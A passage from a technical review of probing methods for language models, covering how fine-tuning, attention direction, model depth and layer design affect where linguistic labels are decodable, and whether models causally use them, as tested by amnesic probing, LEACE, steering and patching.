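Engineers often fine-tune a model, which means continuing its training on a particular task. A researcher can then freeze the fine-tuned model and probe it in the usual way. Fine-tuning does not use the probe's labels, so comparing the results with those from the original model shows how fine-tuning affected linguistic information that the new task may not have needed.

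*What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues, 2020) studied how fine-tuning changes BERT, using probes, direct comparisons of the vectors, and experiments that disabled parts of the model. Fine-tuning did not erase the linguistic information. It mainly changed the top layers, but the depth of the changes depended on the task. Training BERT to parse dependencies altered most of the model, while training it to answer questions or to judge whether one sentence follows from another had much shallower effects.

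A cumulative probe can miss a change near the top of the model that a single-layer probe detects. Suppose a probe on the top layer of a 12-layer model labels 88% of words correctly before fine-tuning and 75% afterwards, while the lower layers stay the same. A single-layer profile shows the loss. A cumulative probe can still predict the label from the lower layers, so its final score may not fall, and the expected layer stays the same. A stable expected layer is therefore poor evidence that fine-tuning left the upper layers unchanged.

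Fayyaz and colleagues found that the amount of change also depends on the model. Fine-tuning changed ELECTRA only slightly and XLNet considerably. From location alone, one would expect the opposite, because ELECTRA has more of its linguistic information in the deeper layers, which fine-tuning usually alters most.

Most people now use models that companies have tuned to follow instructions. *Holmes*, a benchmark that trains linear probes on frozen models, found that instruction tuning and model design both affect probe scores, particularly for word forms and syntax. It checks the probes with control tasks and code lengths, and it draws on a review of more than 270 earlier probing studies. But it ranks models with a single score for how well probes can read linguistic properties from them, so it can't show whether tuning moves the best layer or raises the score at the same layer.

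### What a left-to-right model can put in a span

Edge probing was designed to work with any encoder, but left-to-right attention changes what each task measures. In the 2019 study's baseball sentence, "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", a left-to-right model can use only "he smoked" as context for "toronto". If the probe still predicts "place" at the top layer, the model may encode that Toronto is a team, but only at a later word, outside the span.

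Tasks with two spans are affected less. In "Mary pushed John", the probe receives the vectors for both "Mary" and "pushed". The vector for "Mary" contains nothing about the verb, but the vector for "pushed" can contain information about Mary. In coreference, the pronoun usually comes after the name, so the vector for "he" can draw on "Barack Obama" and everything in between. Part-of-speech, constituent and entity tasks each use one span, which may come too early in the sentence for the model to determine its label.

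In left-to-right models, the missing context to the right of a span could lower the expected layer of the one-span tasks. If a bidirectional model adds that context in its higher layers, a left-to-right model has nothing to add there, so its probing scores stop improving at an earlier layer. Syntax would then seem to come earlier for a reason unrelated to a pipeline.

The way a researcher turns a span into one vector also matters more in a left-to-right model. In "strawberry ice cream", the vector for "strawberry" contains nothing about "cream", whereas the vector for "cream" can draw on the whole phrase. Using only the first token of each span discards most of the model's information about the phrase, although it may work tolerably well for BERT. The original edge probe avoids this by learning how much weight to give each token. A simple average falls in between, because it mixes the last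 token's vector, which can draw on the whole phrase, with less informative ones.

The best way to measure the effect of attention direction would be to probe pairs of models that differ only in that. Weller and colleagues trained such pairs for *Seq vs Seq*, each with a bidirectional and a left-to-right model, using the same data and recipe. Applying the eight tasks to each layer of these models would separate the effect of attention direction from the effects of size and training data, which differ greatly between BERT and most current models.

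### Twenty-five models and eight tasks

The broadest attempt to repeat the 2019 result is *Echoes of BERT*, which Li and Subramani released in October 2025. They tested 25 models on eight linguistic tasks in English, probing every layer separately. The models included BERT and its relative DeBERTa, the early left-to-right model GPT-2, and newer left-to-right families such as Pythia, OLMo 2, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1.

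Li and Subramani concluded that the layers of modern models follow the order of the classical pipeline. They associated part of speech and dependencies with early layers, entities and semantic roles with middle layers, and coreference and relations with later layers. They reported the same pattern for models as different as BERT, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2.

This is a coarser claim than the one from 2019. It puts the tasks in three bands, and it leaves the order within each band open. That is a sensible retreat, because several of the 2019 differences were too small to be reliable. The bands can be compared with the 2019 averages for BERT-large:

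| Band in *Echoes of BERT* | Tasks | Expected layer, 2019 | Center of gravity, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Part of speech, dependencies | 3.39, 5.69 | 11.68, 13.75 |
| Middle | Entities, semantic roles | 4.64, 6.54 | 13.16, 13.63 |
| Late | Coreference, relations | 9.47, 9.40 | 15.80, 12.83 |

The late band matches the 2019 expected layers well, but the early and middle bands overlap in those layers because dependencies had a higher expected layer than entities. Li and Subramani's bands agree better with the textbook pipeline than Tenney and colleagues' own measurements did. The 2019 centers of gravity fit the bands less well, because relations had a lower value than three of the four tasks in the first two bands. Some of these discrepancies are unsurprising because the 2025 study used single-layer probes, while the 2019 averages came from cumulative and mixed ones.

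The label "discourse" also doesn't fit the late band well. Coreference often connects sentences, but a relation in the original edge-probing suite links two things mentioned in the same sentence, and a probe can often recognize it from a word such as "caused". If relations are easiest to read in the later layers, it is probably not because they involve longer stretches of text.

The 25 models provide fewer than 25 independent confirmations of the task order because they share much of what could produce it. Slobodkin and colleagues showed that the distance between the relevant words can move a task to a higher or lower layer. If the coreference examples in a test set involve longer distances than the dependency examples, that difference is present for all 25 models. Adding models shows that the order doesn't depend on one network, but ruling out dependence on the examples requires changing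 or rebalancing the test data. Models from the same family also resemble each other in design and training data, which further reduces the number of independent tests.

Still, models that predict the next word show a similar progression, which makes it much less likely that the 2019 order was an accident of filling in blanks or of BERT's particular training run. This is good evidence that something common to transformers and English text makes syntax labels easiest to read at lower layers than those where coreference labels are easiest to read.

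The paper's first version, from June 2025, was called *Model Internal Sleuthing* and dealt with word identity and inflection. The October version added the eight tasks and changed the title. The version that appeared at a major conference in July 2026, *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2026), went back to the old title, and its abstract mentions neither the eight tasks nor the pipeline. It presents results on word identity and inflection for 25 models and six languages.

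### Word identity and inflection

The results for lemma and inflection differ from the three bands. A lemma is the dictionary form of a word, such as "walk" for "walked" and "walking". Inflection is the grammatical information that distinguishes a word's forms, such as past tense or plural. Both are properties of a single word, so a probe can often predict them without context.

In the first version of the study, Li and Subramani found that linear probes predicted inflection with 0.9 to 1.0 accuracy at every layer. Lemmas were easy to read in the early layers but harder to read with a linear probe in later layers. *Model Internal Sleuthing* reports the same contrast across its 25 models. It interprets this as a tradeoff between preserving word identity and forming compact vectors that help with prediction.

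The steady accuracy for inflection does not fit the idea that one group of layers computes it and passes the result to the next. If a probe can decode "plural" about equally well from layer 1 to the top, the best single layer is nearly arbitrary and can vary widely between runs by chance. Inflection is decodable throughout because many words carry it in their form, and perhaps also because later layers use it. For example, predicting the correct form of an English verb requires information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

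The two properties also differed on control tasks. The inflection probes were highly selective, but the lemma probes were not, which Li and Subramani took as a sign of memorization. This difference is to be expected from the labels. Many different words share each of the few inflectional categories, so a probe can find a general pattern. A lemma is almost a label for one word, so learning thousands of them is close to learning a lookup table. Low selectivity here is therefore weak evidence about whether the encoder represents lemmas well.

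The deeper layers may retain lexical information even as linear accuracy falls, because Li and Subramani described that information as increasingly nonlinear in those layers. The vector for "walked" may still distinguish it from "ran", but in a form that depends on the rest of the sentence.

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, dispute how steady the decline is. They found that word identity fluctuates with depth, with no clean transition from words in the lower layers to meaning in the higher ones. They warn that overlap in wording often shapes a model's vectors more than meaning does. The two studies share an author, Subramani, and may disagree because a lemma probe and a measure of overlap in wording can respond to different features of the same vectors. Two sentences may have similar vectors because they share words,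 even at a layer where a linear probe struggles to identify each lemma.

Tikhomirova and Wulff found an earlier peak for lexical properties, which is compatible with either a steady or an uneven decline. The evidence therefore supports an average tendency from form to meaning more strongly than it supports a boundary where one replaces the other.

Li and Subramani also probed copies of OLMo 2 and Pythia saved at different points in training. The models acquired their linguistic organization within the first few thousand training steps, and the encoding then slowly weakened. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing*, the representation of inflection settles early, while that of word identity continues to change. A layer profile therefore describes a model at one stage of training, and two models of the same design could have different profiles because one trained for longer.

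### Relative depth

Layer 12 is the top of BERT-base and the middle of BERT-large. To compare models with different numbers of layers, researchers often use relative depth, which is the layer number divided by the total:

$$d = \frac{\ell}{L}$$

In 2019, the expected layer for coreference in BERT-large was 9.47, or 39% of the way up the model. The same relative depth in a 64-layer model is about layer 25.

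For each model that Tikhomirova and Wulff tested, the last column gives the number of layers in a tenth of the model's depth, to show how many layers a small difference in relative depth can span.

| Model | Weights | Layers | Numbers per vector | Layers per tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 336 million | 24 | 1,024 | 2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 billion | 24 | 2,880 | 2.4 |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 40 | 5,120 | 4.0 |
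| Gemma-3-27B | 27 billion | 62 | 5,376 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 64 | 5,120 | 6.4 |

Models can do different amounts of computation to reach the same relative depth. A token passes through 12 layers with about 150 million weights in total to reach the middle of BERT-large, and through 32 layers with roughly 16 billion to reach the middle of Qwen3-32B. GPT-OSS-20B has the same number of layers as BERT-large, but its layers are far larger. However, it uses only some of its weights for each token.

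Relative depth can mislead when comparing models of different sizes, because some work may need a fixed number of successive steps instead of being spread evenly over the layers. Suppose that connecting a pronoun to a name takes four steps, each of which depends on the one before, and that a layer can do one of them. A model could then finish at layer 4 whether it has 12 layers or 64. The task's relative depth would fall from 0.33 in the smaller model to 0.06 in the larger one, and a researcher might conclude that the larger model solves it earlier, although both solve it at the same layer.

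Testing models of different depths from the same family can show which description is closer. If a task's expected layer is $E_1$ in a model with $L_1$ layers and $E_2$ in one with $L_2$, a simple measure is

$$b = \frac{\ln(E_2/E_1)}{\ln(L_2/L_1)}$$

The value of $b$ is 1 if the task stays at the same relative depth and 0 if it stays at the same layer. If the expected layer rises from 4 to 5 when the number of layers doubles from 12 to 24, $b$ is about 0.32, which is closer to a fixed layer than to a fixed proportion. *Derivational Probing* found a small rise of this kind between the two sizes of BERT, whereas the stretching effect that Tenney and colleagues described implies a value close to 1.

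Non-linguistic properties can also appear at different depths in different models. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) found that the depth at which a probe can detect whether a model distinguishes a test from ordinary use changes with the model's size. So a researcher who finds the best layer in a small model cannot assume that the same relative depth will be best in a larger one.

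The design of a layer affects the comparison as well. In BERT and GPT-2, the feed-forward step receives the result of the attention step. In Pythia, both steps receive the same input and work in parallel. Leaving out rescaling, and writing $A$ and $F$ for the two steps, the outputs are

$$\text{in sequence: } h' = h + A(h) + F\big(h + A(h)\big), \qquad \text{in parallel: } h' = h + A(h) + F(h)$$

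When "met" follows "the", attention in a sequential layer can copy information about "the" into the vector for "met", and the feed-forward step in the same layer can then use both words to classify "met" as a noun. In a parallel layer, the feed-forward step does not have that information yet, so the classification has to wait for the next layer. Twelve sequential layers therefore allow up to 24 successive steps, while twelve parallel layers allow only 12. A one-layer difference between two such models may be due only to this difference in layer design.

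### Probing inside a layer

Instead of the vector that leaves a layer, a researcher can probe the intermediate results in the same equations, often called modules: the output of the attention step, the output of the feed-forward step, or the sum halfway through. Attention consists of several heads that run in parallel, 16 per layer in BERT-large, and each can have its own probe. A label may be easier to read from one of these modules than from the output of any whole layer.

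Module-level probing can help separate what a layer adds to the running sum from what it passes on. The output of a layer's attention step contains only what that step adds. If a probe can read the part of speech of "Met" from the attention output at layer 3, attention at that layer is bringing in, or repeating, information that helps identify that part of speech.

A module can repeat information that earlier layers already supplied, so a successful probe on its output doesn't show where the model first computed the label. The output can even carry information that the module is removing from the running sum. Suppose one value in the sum is +1 for plural words and −1 for singular ones, and the feed-forward step adds −1 for plural words and +1 for singular ones. A probe on the feed-forward output predicts grammatical number perfectly, but the value in the sum that leaves the layer is 0 for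 every word, so it no longer distinguishes plural from singular.

Searching more places also makes it easier to find a good score by luck. Suppose every place is equally good and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of half a point. With 24 layers, the best score will be about 1.0 point too high on average. With three places per layer (72 in total), the excess rises to about 1.2 points, and with all 384 attention heads of BERT-large it is about 1.5. Many of the differences between neighbouring layers in probing studies are smaller than that. A researcher who wants to show that a module is better than the layer around it should therefore choose the module on one set of examples and compare it with the layer on another, preferably with several random seeds.

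## Whether models use what the probe finds

A probe's score can't show whether the model uses the label, however carefully researchers choose the probe and the test data. To find out, they have trained models on tasks where a label is useless, compared probe scores with models' predictions, and altered the vectors to see whether the output changes.

### How a readable label can be idle

A label may be readable only because it follows from something else that the model needs. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives an example, using small transformers that process nested brackets such as "( [ ] )". To close a bracket correctly, a model only needs to know which bracket it must match. Probes could read this from the vectors, along with nesting depth and a measure of distance. Removing the parts of the vectors that held depth and distance had almost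 no effect on performance, but blocking attention from the closing bracket to its partner made performance collapse.

A label may also remain in the running sum after it was useful at a lower layer. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) found signs of this for the size of numbers. At layer 5, shifting the vectors along the direction that encodes size changed the probability of the model's answer by 2.8 percentage points, about four times the effect of a control shift. Similar shifts in late layers had no such effect, although size was still encoded there. According to the study, late layers might use size in a form that a shift along one direction doesn't affect.

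Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy found in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) that a probe can read a label from a model even when the label was useless throughout training. They trained models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. From about 393,000 sentence pairs, they selected 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help the models decide.

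They then probed the trained models for tense on other sentences, where guessing would give 50% accuracy. For one recurrent network, the probe reached 82.8%, compared with 82.9% for the same network trained on an equally large ordinary sample. Memorized verbs can't explain this accuracy, because the probe's training and test sets shared no target words. Results were similar when probing for whether subjects and objects were singular or plural.

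Most of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When training started from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell to 63.1% for the past-tense pairs and 63.8% for the ordinary sample. In a test with artificial strings, Ravichander and colleagues inserted an irrelevant letter at random. Probes detected the letter well above chance, but less well in smaller networks, so networks may retain irrelevant information partly because they have spare capacity.

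These models are older and simpler than BERT and were trained on a different task. Tense and number clearly help predict a hidden word, so the experiment gives no reason to think that BERT ignores them.

### Amnesic probing, step by step

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested BERT-base more directly, by removing a property from its vectors and measuring how well it still predicted words. They first train a linear probe for the property. If the probe distinguishes two labels along a direction $w$, they remove that direction from every vector $h$:

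$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

For example, if $h = (3, 4)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, the new vector is $(-0.5, 0.5)$. Its dot product with $w$ is zero. The same is true of every other vector after this step, so the probe can no longer distinguish the labels.

Another direction may still encode the label, so they train a new probe on the altered vectors, remove its direction too, and repeat. They stop when a new probe is barely more accurate than always guessing the most frequent label. With more than two labels, each round removes about one direction per label. For 45 part-of-speech tags, 13 rounds removed 585 of the 768 dimensions.

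Such a large change could harm the model whatever information it removed, so Elazar and colleagues ran two controls. In the first, they removed the same number of random directions. In the second, they gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its word-prediction step. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the labels can explain the damage.

The table shows the results for BERT's final layer when the word itself is visible in the input. Before any removal, the model identified about 94% of the words correctly.

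| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

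Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a label that probes can read but the model doesn't use at this point. Probes found them with 83 to 85% accuracy, against about 59% for guessing, but removing them did no harm. Removing either set of part-of-speech tags did far more damage than random removal. Removing dependency labels left the model with almost no performance, but random removal caused most of the same damage.

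Elazar and colleagues report that probe accuracy did not correlate with how much removing a property harmed word prediction. The rank correlation had a magnitude of only about 0.09, but six properties are too few to estimate the true value with any precision. The harm also perfectly tracked the number of directions removed, which ranged from 738 for dependency labels down to 22 for the ends of phrases. Subtracting the harm caused by removing random directions raises the correlation with probe accuracy to about 0.58, which is still not statistically significant. The study shows that a high probe score doesn't guarantee that the model uses the property, but it can't show that probe accuracy and use are unrelated.

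The loss of accuracy also varied by part of speech. In a version where BERT had to predict hidden words, removing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags cut accuracy from 82% to 17% on determiners and from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. This makes sense because English has few determiners and thousands of nouns, so knowing a hidden word's part of speech narrows the choice far more when the word is a determiner. With the information removed, BERT predicted "rotate" in place of "and" and "final" in place of "a" in some sentences.

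### Collateral damage and what removal leaves behind

Repeated projection removes much more than the property. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment on three properties and compared the original method with two gentler ones. Mean projection removes only one direction per label, the one between that label's average vector and the average for all the other labels, and needs no repeated training. LEACE removes all the information a linear probe could use while changing the vectors as little as possible. The table shows word accuracy after each kind of removal, with the matching random control in brackets.

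| Method | Dependency label | Part of speech, 45 tags | Part of speech, 12 tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated projection | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

With the original method, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property in two of the three cases, so those results are not evidence that BERT uses the property. The gentler methods caused much smaller drops, but their random controls hardly affected the model, so the drops were specific to the properties removed. BERT seems to use all three properties, though far less than the original scores suggested. Dependency labels had seemed the most important, but with the gentler methods they matter less than the 45 part-of-speech tags.

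*LEACE* (2023), which introduced the third method, states its goal as an optimization problem. If $z$ is the label, written as a list of zeros with a single one, the method chooses the altered vector $h'$ to satisfy

$$\min \; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h' - h \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{Cov}(h', z) = 0$$

The condition means that no weighted sum of the numbers in the vector correlates with any label. For 18 part-of-speech tags in BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of repeated projection removed 360 and still left some of the information.

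All these methods remove only what a linear probe can find. Suppose one number in the vector is 0 for nouns and either +2 or −2, equally often, for verbs. The average is 0 for both, so there is no correlation for LEACE to remove. But the feed-forward step in the next layer is nonlinear and could separate nouns from verbs by the number's absolute value. If word prediction is unharmed after removal, the model may still be using the property in this form. Removing nonlinear information is much harder, and *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can do it in general without damaging other information.

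Interventions on individual features have a similar problem with redundancy. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a vector into many features, few of which are active at once. Information about hypernymy, such as the relation of "animal" to "dog", was spread over many features. Activating the most relevant ones was enough to make a probe predict the relation, but disrupting them had little effect because others carried the same information. Finding no effect from disrupting a few features is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use the information. The measured effects were on the probe's predictions, not on the text a model would produce.

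### Where removal does the most damage

Repeating the removal at each layer gives a profile to compare with the probe's. Elazar and colleagues removed a property from one layer, ran the remaining layers as usual, and measured the accuracy of the final word prediction. When BERT could see the words, removing part of speech did the most damage at layer 11 of 12, where it lowered accuracy by 41 percentage points more than random removal did. The drop from removing entity information also peaked at layer 11, at 31 points. *LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech experiment with its gentler method and found only mild effects before layer 8 and the largest drop at layer 11.

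This is almost the opposite of the probing result, which had placed part of speech near the bottom of BERT. But damage at layer 11 doesn't mean that BERT first computes the label there, because removing a label from a lower layer may do little harm if later layers can recompute it from the word and its context. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by training new probes on the layers above. Accuracy in later layers was only 6 to 13 points below normal when they removed part of speech from one of the first seven layers, but 17 to 46 points below when they removed it higher up. The damage profile is therefore biased towards high layers, where the model has little chance to recover the label.

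The profile changed when BERT had to predict hidden words. Part of speech then mattered most around layer 3 and at layer 12, entities at layer 4, phrase starts at layers 5 and 7, and phrase ends at layer 6. This is closer to the order that Tenney and colleagues reported, although they probed visible words. Phrase boundaries, which seemed useless at the final layer, also had some effect in the middle layers. The layer where a property matters most therefore depends on what the model is doing with the word as well as on the property. These profiles come from repeated projection, so the unintended removal of other information may have affected them too.

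Removing a label at every layer is one way to stop a model from rebuilding it. *LEACE* did this with part of speech in left-to-right models, refitting the removal at each layer after altering the layers below it. It measured prediction loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. In the 7-billion-weight version of Meta's LLaMA, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. An older removal method raised it to 3.24, so using only that method would have greatly overestimated the importance of part of speech.

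This is strong evidence that such models depend on linearly readable part-of-speech information, but the size of the effect is uncertain. In the 12-billion-weight version of Pythia, the loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20, higher than the 2.66 that would come from predicting words from their overall frequencies alone. A model that had lost only part of speech should do better than this baseline, so some of the damage probably comes from giving later layers vectors unlike any in training. The experiment also doesn't show which layers matter, because it alters them all. Removing the part-of-speech label from layer $k$ upwards, for each value of $k$, would show how the effect varies by layer without letting the model rebuild the label.

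### Syntactic probes and grammatical choices

If models rely on the structures that probes find, models with better probe scores might also have better grammar. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) looked for this relationship in 32 models with up to 8 billion weights. They used linear probes, not the edge-probing suite, to reconstruct a sentence's dependency tree, either from the distances between word vectors or by picking the word that each word depends on.

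To measure grammar, they used BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has one grammatical sentence and one ungrammatical one, such as "The guests who conceal every waiter donate" and the same sentence with "donates". A model gets the pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

None of the three kinds of probe significantly predicted which models would do better on BLiMP overall. Of the 13 grammatical phenomena, only agreement between words like "himself" and the noun they refer to gave a significant result. That result may be spurious, because a control probe trained on similarity of meaning predicted accuracy on another phenomenon, irregular word forms. Most models also do well on much of BLiMP, which leaves little variation for a probe to predict.

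Agarwal and colleagues then looked at single sentences in four difficult sets. For each pair, they recorded whether the probe found the critical edge, such as the link between "guests" and "donate", and whether the model chose the right sentence. In three of the four sets, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong in about 40 to 60% of pairs for most models.

Agreement at that level is about what chance would produce. If a probe finds the edge in 70% of sentences and the model chooses the correct verb in 60%, the two results would match in 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% of sentences even if they were unrelated. So for these constructions, the probe's success in finding the edge is a poor predictor of whether the model will get the verb right.

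This doesn't prove that models don't use syntax. The probe might miss an edge that the model encodes in another form. The model might also carry the plural from "guests" to "donate" without representing the whole tree. And a model can encode the correct edge but still get the verb wrong because the nearby singular noun "waiter" has more influence on its prediction.

Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, found a pattern that fits this last possibility. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one who should leave, but in "John promised Mary to leave", it is John. Picking the nearest noun therefore works only for the first sentence. A Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights chose the correct paraphrase 96% of the time on sentences like the first but 58% of the time on sentences like the second, although a linear probe identified the right person every time on the second kind.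 The size of the gap is uncertain because the benchmark has only 48 items in three languages and the probe's score is the best over many layers and combinations of words.

### Analogies in probes and prompts

A similar comparison for analogies shows that a probe's advantage can easily mislead. *When Models Know More Than They Say* tested models on rhetorical parallels (phrases that mirror each other in form and meaning) in Augustine's Latin sermons. Given one phrase, the model or probe had to rank other phrases from the same sermon by how closely they paralleled it. A ranking scores 1 if every true parallel is placed ahead of all the other phrases.

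Probes on a small Llama 3 model scored about 0.93, but the model scored only 0.18 when prompted to rate the phrases. For analogies between whole stories, probing and prompting both scored about 0.35. The study concludes that the model encodes rhetorical structure but can't use it to follow the instruction.

However, parallel phrases are usually close together, and a baseline that used only the distance between phrases scored 0.98, higher than the probe. The vectors came from running the whole sermon through the model, so they could carry information about position. The prompts listed the candidates in random order to remove this clue. The probe may have succeeded largely by detecting which phrases were neighbours, while the prompted model had to recognize the parallel itself. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 0.90 when prompted, so the task is possible without the clue. The gap of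 0.75 for the small Llama model is therefore poor evidence of hidden knowledge about rhetoric.

### Steering tests a direction

Steering adds information to a vector instead of removing it. In the 2025 experiments on inflection, *Model Internal Sleuthing* calculated the average vector $\mu_i$ for each category, such as past tense or plural, and built a steering vector from the averages:

$$s_i = \mu_i - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{|C|-1} \sum_{j \neq i} \mu_j$$

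where $C$ is the set of categories and $\lambda$ controls how strongly the vector points away from the others. Adding this vector changed a classifier's predictions for nearly all of 1,000 test words, at almost every layer of most models. In the Qwen2.5 models, the share fell to 60 to 70% about a tenth of the way up.

*Model Internal Sleuthing* measured only the classifier's predictions, not the model's output, so these experiments show that the classifier responds to a simple direction in the vectors but not that the model does. Moving a vector a long way towards the average for "plural" should make a good classifier answer "plural", whether or not any later layer of the model uses that information.

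To test whether a model uses the plural direction, researchers can add it to the vector for "guest" and check whether the model then prefers "are" to "is". *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar experiment. The researchers first searched for features whose values separated singular from plural nouns, then tested which of them affected the model's choice of verb form. One feature, apparently in the feed-forward step of the first layer, had a strong effect. Making the model treat a noun as singular by lowering this feature was easier than making it treat a noun as plural by raising it. All the test sentences had the same number of tokens, so the result may not extend to sentences of other lengths.

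Being able to read a variable along a direction doesn't guarantee that steering along it will change the model's output as intended. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) trained probes on six sizes of Pythia at eight points in training, using tasks that involved choosing answers rather than assigning linguistic labels. The probes were almost perfect from the earliest checkpoint, but in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and checkpoint, steering along the probe's direction affected the answer no more than random directions typically did. In four others it made the answer worse. Steering more strongly didn't help.

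Xun concludes that information becomes readable before it affects behaviour. Another possibility is that the best direction for reading a variable may be the wrong one for changing it. Suppose one number in a vector is the sum of plurality and topic, and another is topic alone. A probe can recover plurality exactly by subtracting the second number from the first. But in real sentences, changing singular to plural alters only the first number. Pushing along the probe's direction raises the first number and lowers the second, so it also changes the topic. If this kind of steering has no effect, that is evidence against using that particular direction, but only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the variable.

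### Patching layer by layer

Patching uses vectors from a real sentence instead of artificial directions. A researcher runs the model on two sentences, copies vectors at one layer from the second run into the first, and then runs the remaining layers. If the output moves closer to the second sentence's output, later layers use something in those vectors. Repeating this at every layer shows how the causal effect varies across layers.

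Suppose a left-to-right model has processed "The guests who arrived" and is predicting "is" or "are" from the vector at "arrived", and that attention at layer 8 copies the plural there from "guests". Replacing the vector for "guests" with the one for "guest" at layer 5 changes the predicted verb. The same replacement at layer 10 has no effect, because the plural has already been copied. A probe on "guests" can still detect the plural at layer 10, so the probe's profile stays high after the causal profile has fallen to zero.

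Lu and colleagues found a gap between the two profiles in instruction-tuned models. Patching gave preliminary evidence that the layer where the model's output step can use the answer comes about ten layers after the one where the probe reads it best. The layers in between may be moving the information or changing its form, but 48 items are too few to locate either layer precisely.

The probing and patching results agree better across layers in *It's How You Ask* (2026), which studied how gender-associated wording affects a model's answers. A linear probe could detect the wording from layer 1 and did best at layer 5. Patching activations between the two prompts in each of 1,034 pairs changed the output most in layers 0 to 7 of 28. This supports the idea that the model uses the information the probe found. But copying whole activations transfers every difference between the two prompts, so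 the effect may come from something other than the feature the probe detects.

*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) found a probe effect over a broad range of layers in English sentences, but a patching effect concentrated near one layer. It measured the effect of patching by the change in the probe's result, so it too leaves open whether the model's output depends on the structure. It also measured this effect only at a layer chosen from the probe results and at the layers next to it, so some of the agreement about location is built into the design. A fairer comparison would patch every layer, measure the effect on the model's choice of words, and only then look at where the probe does best.
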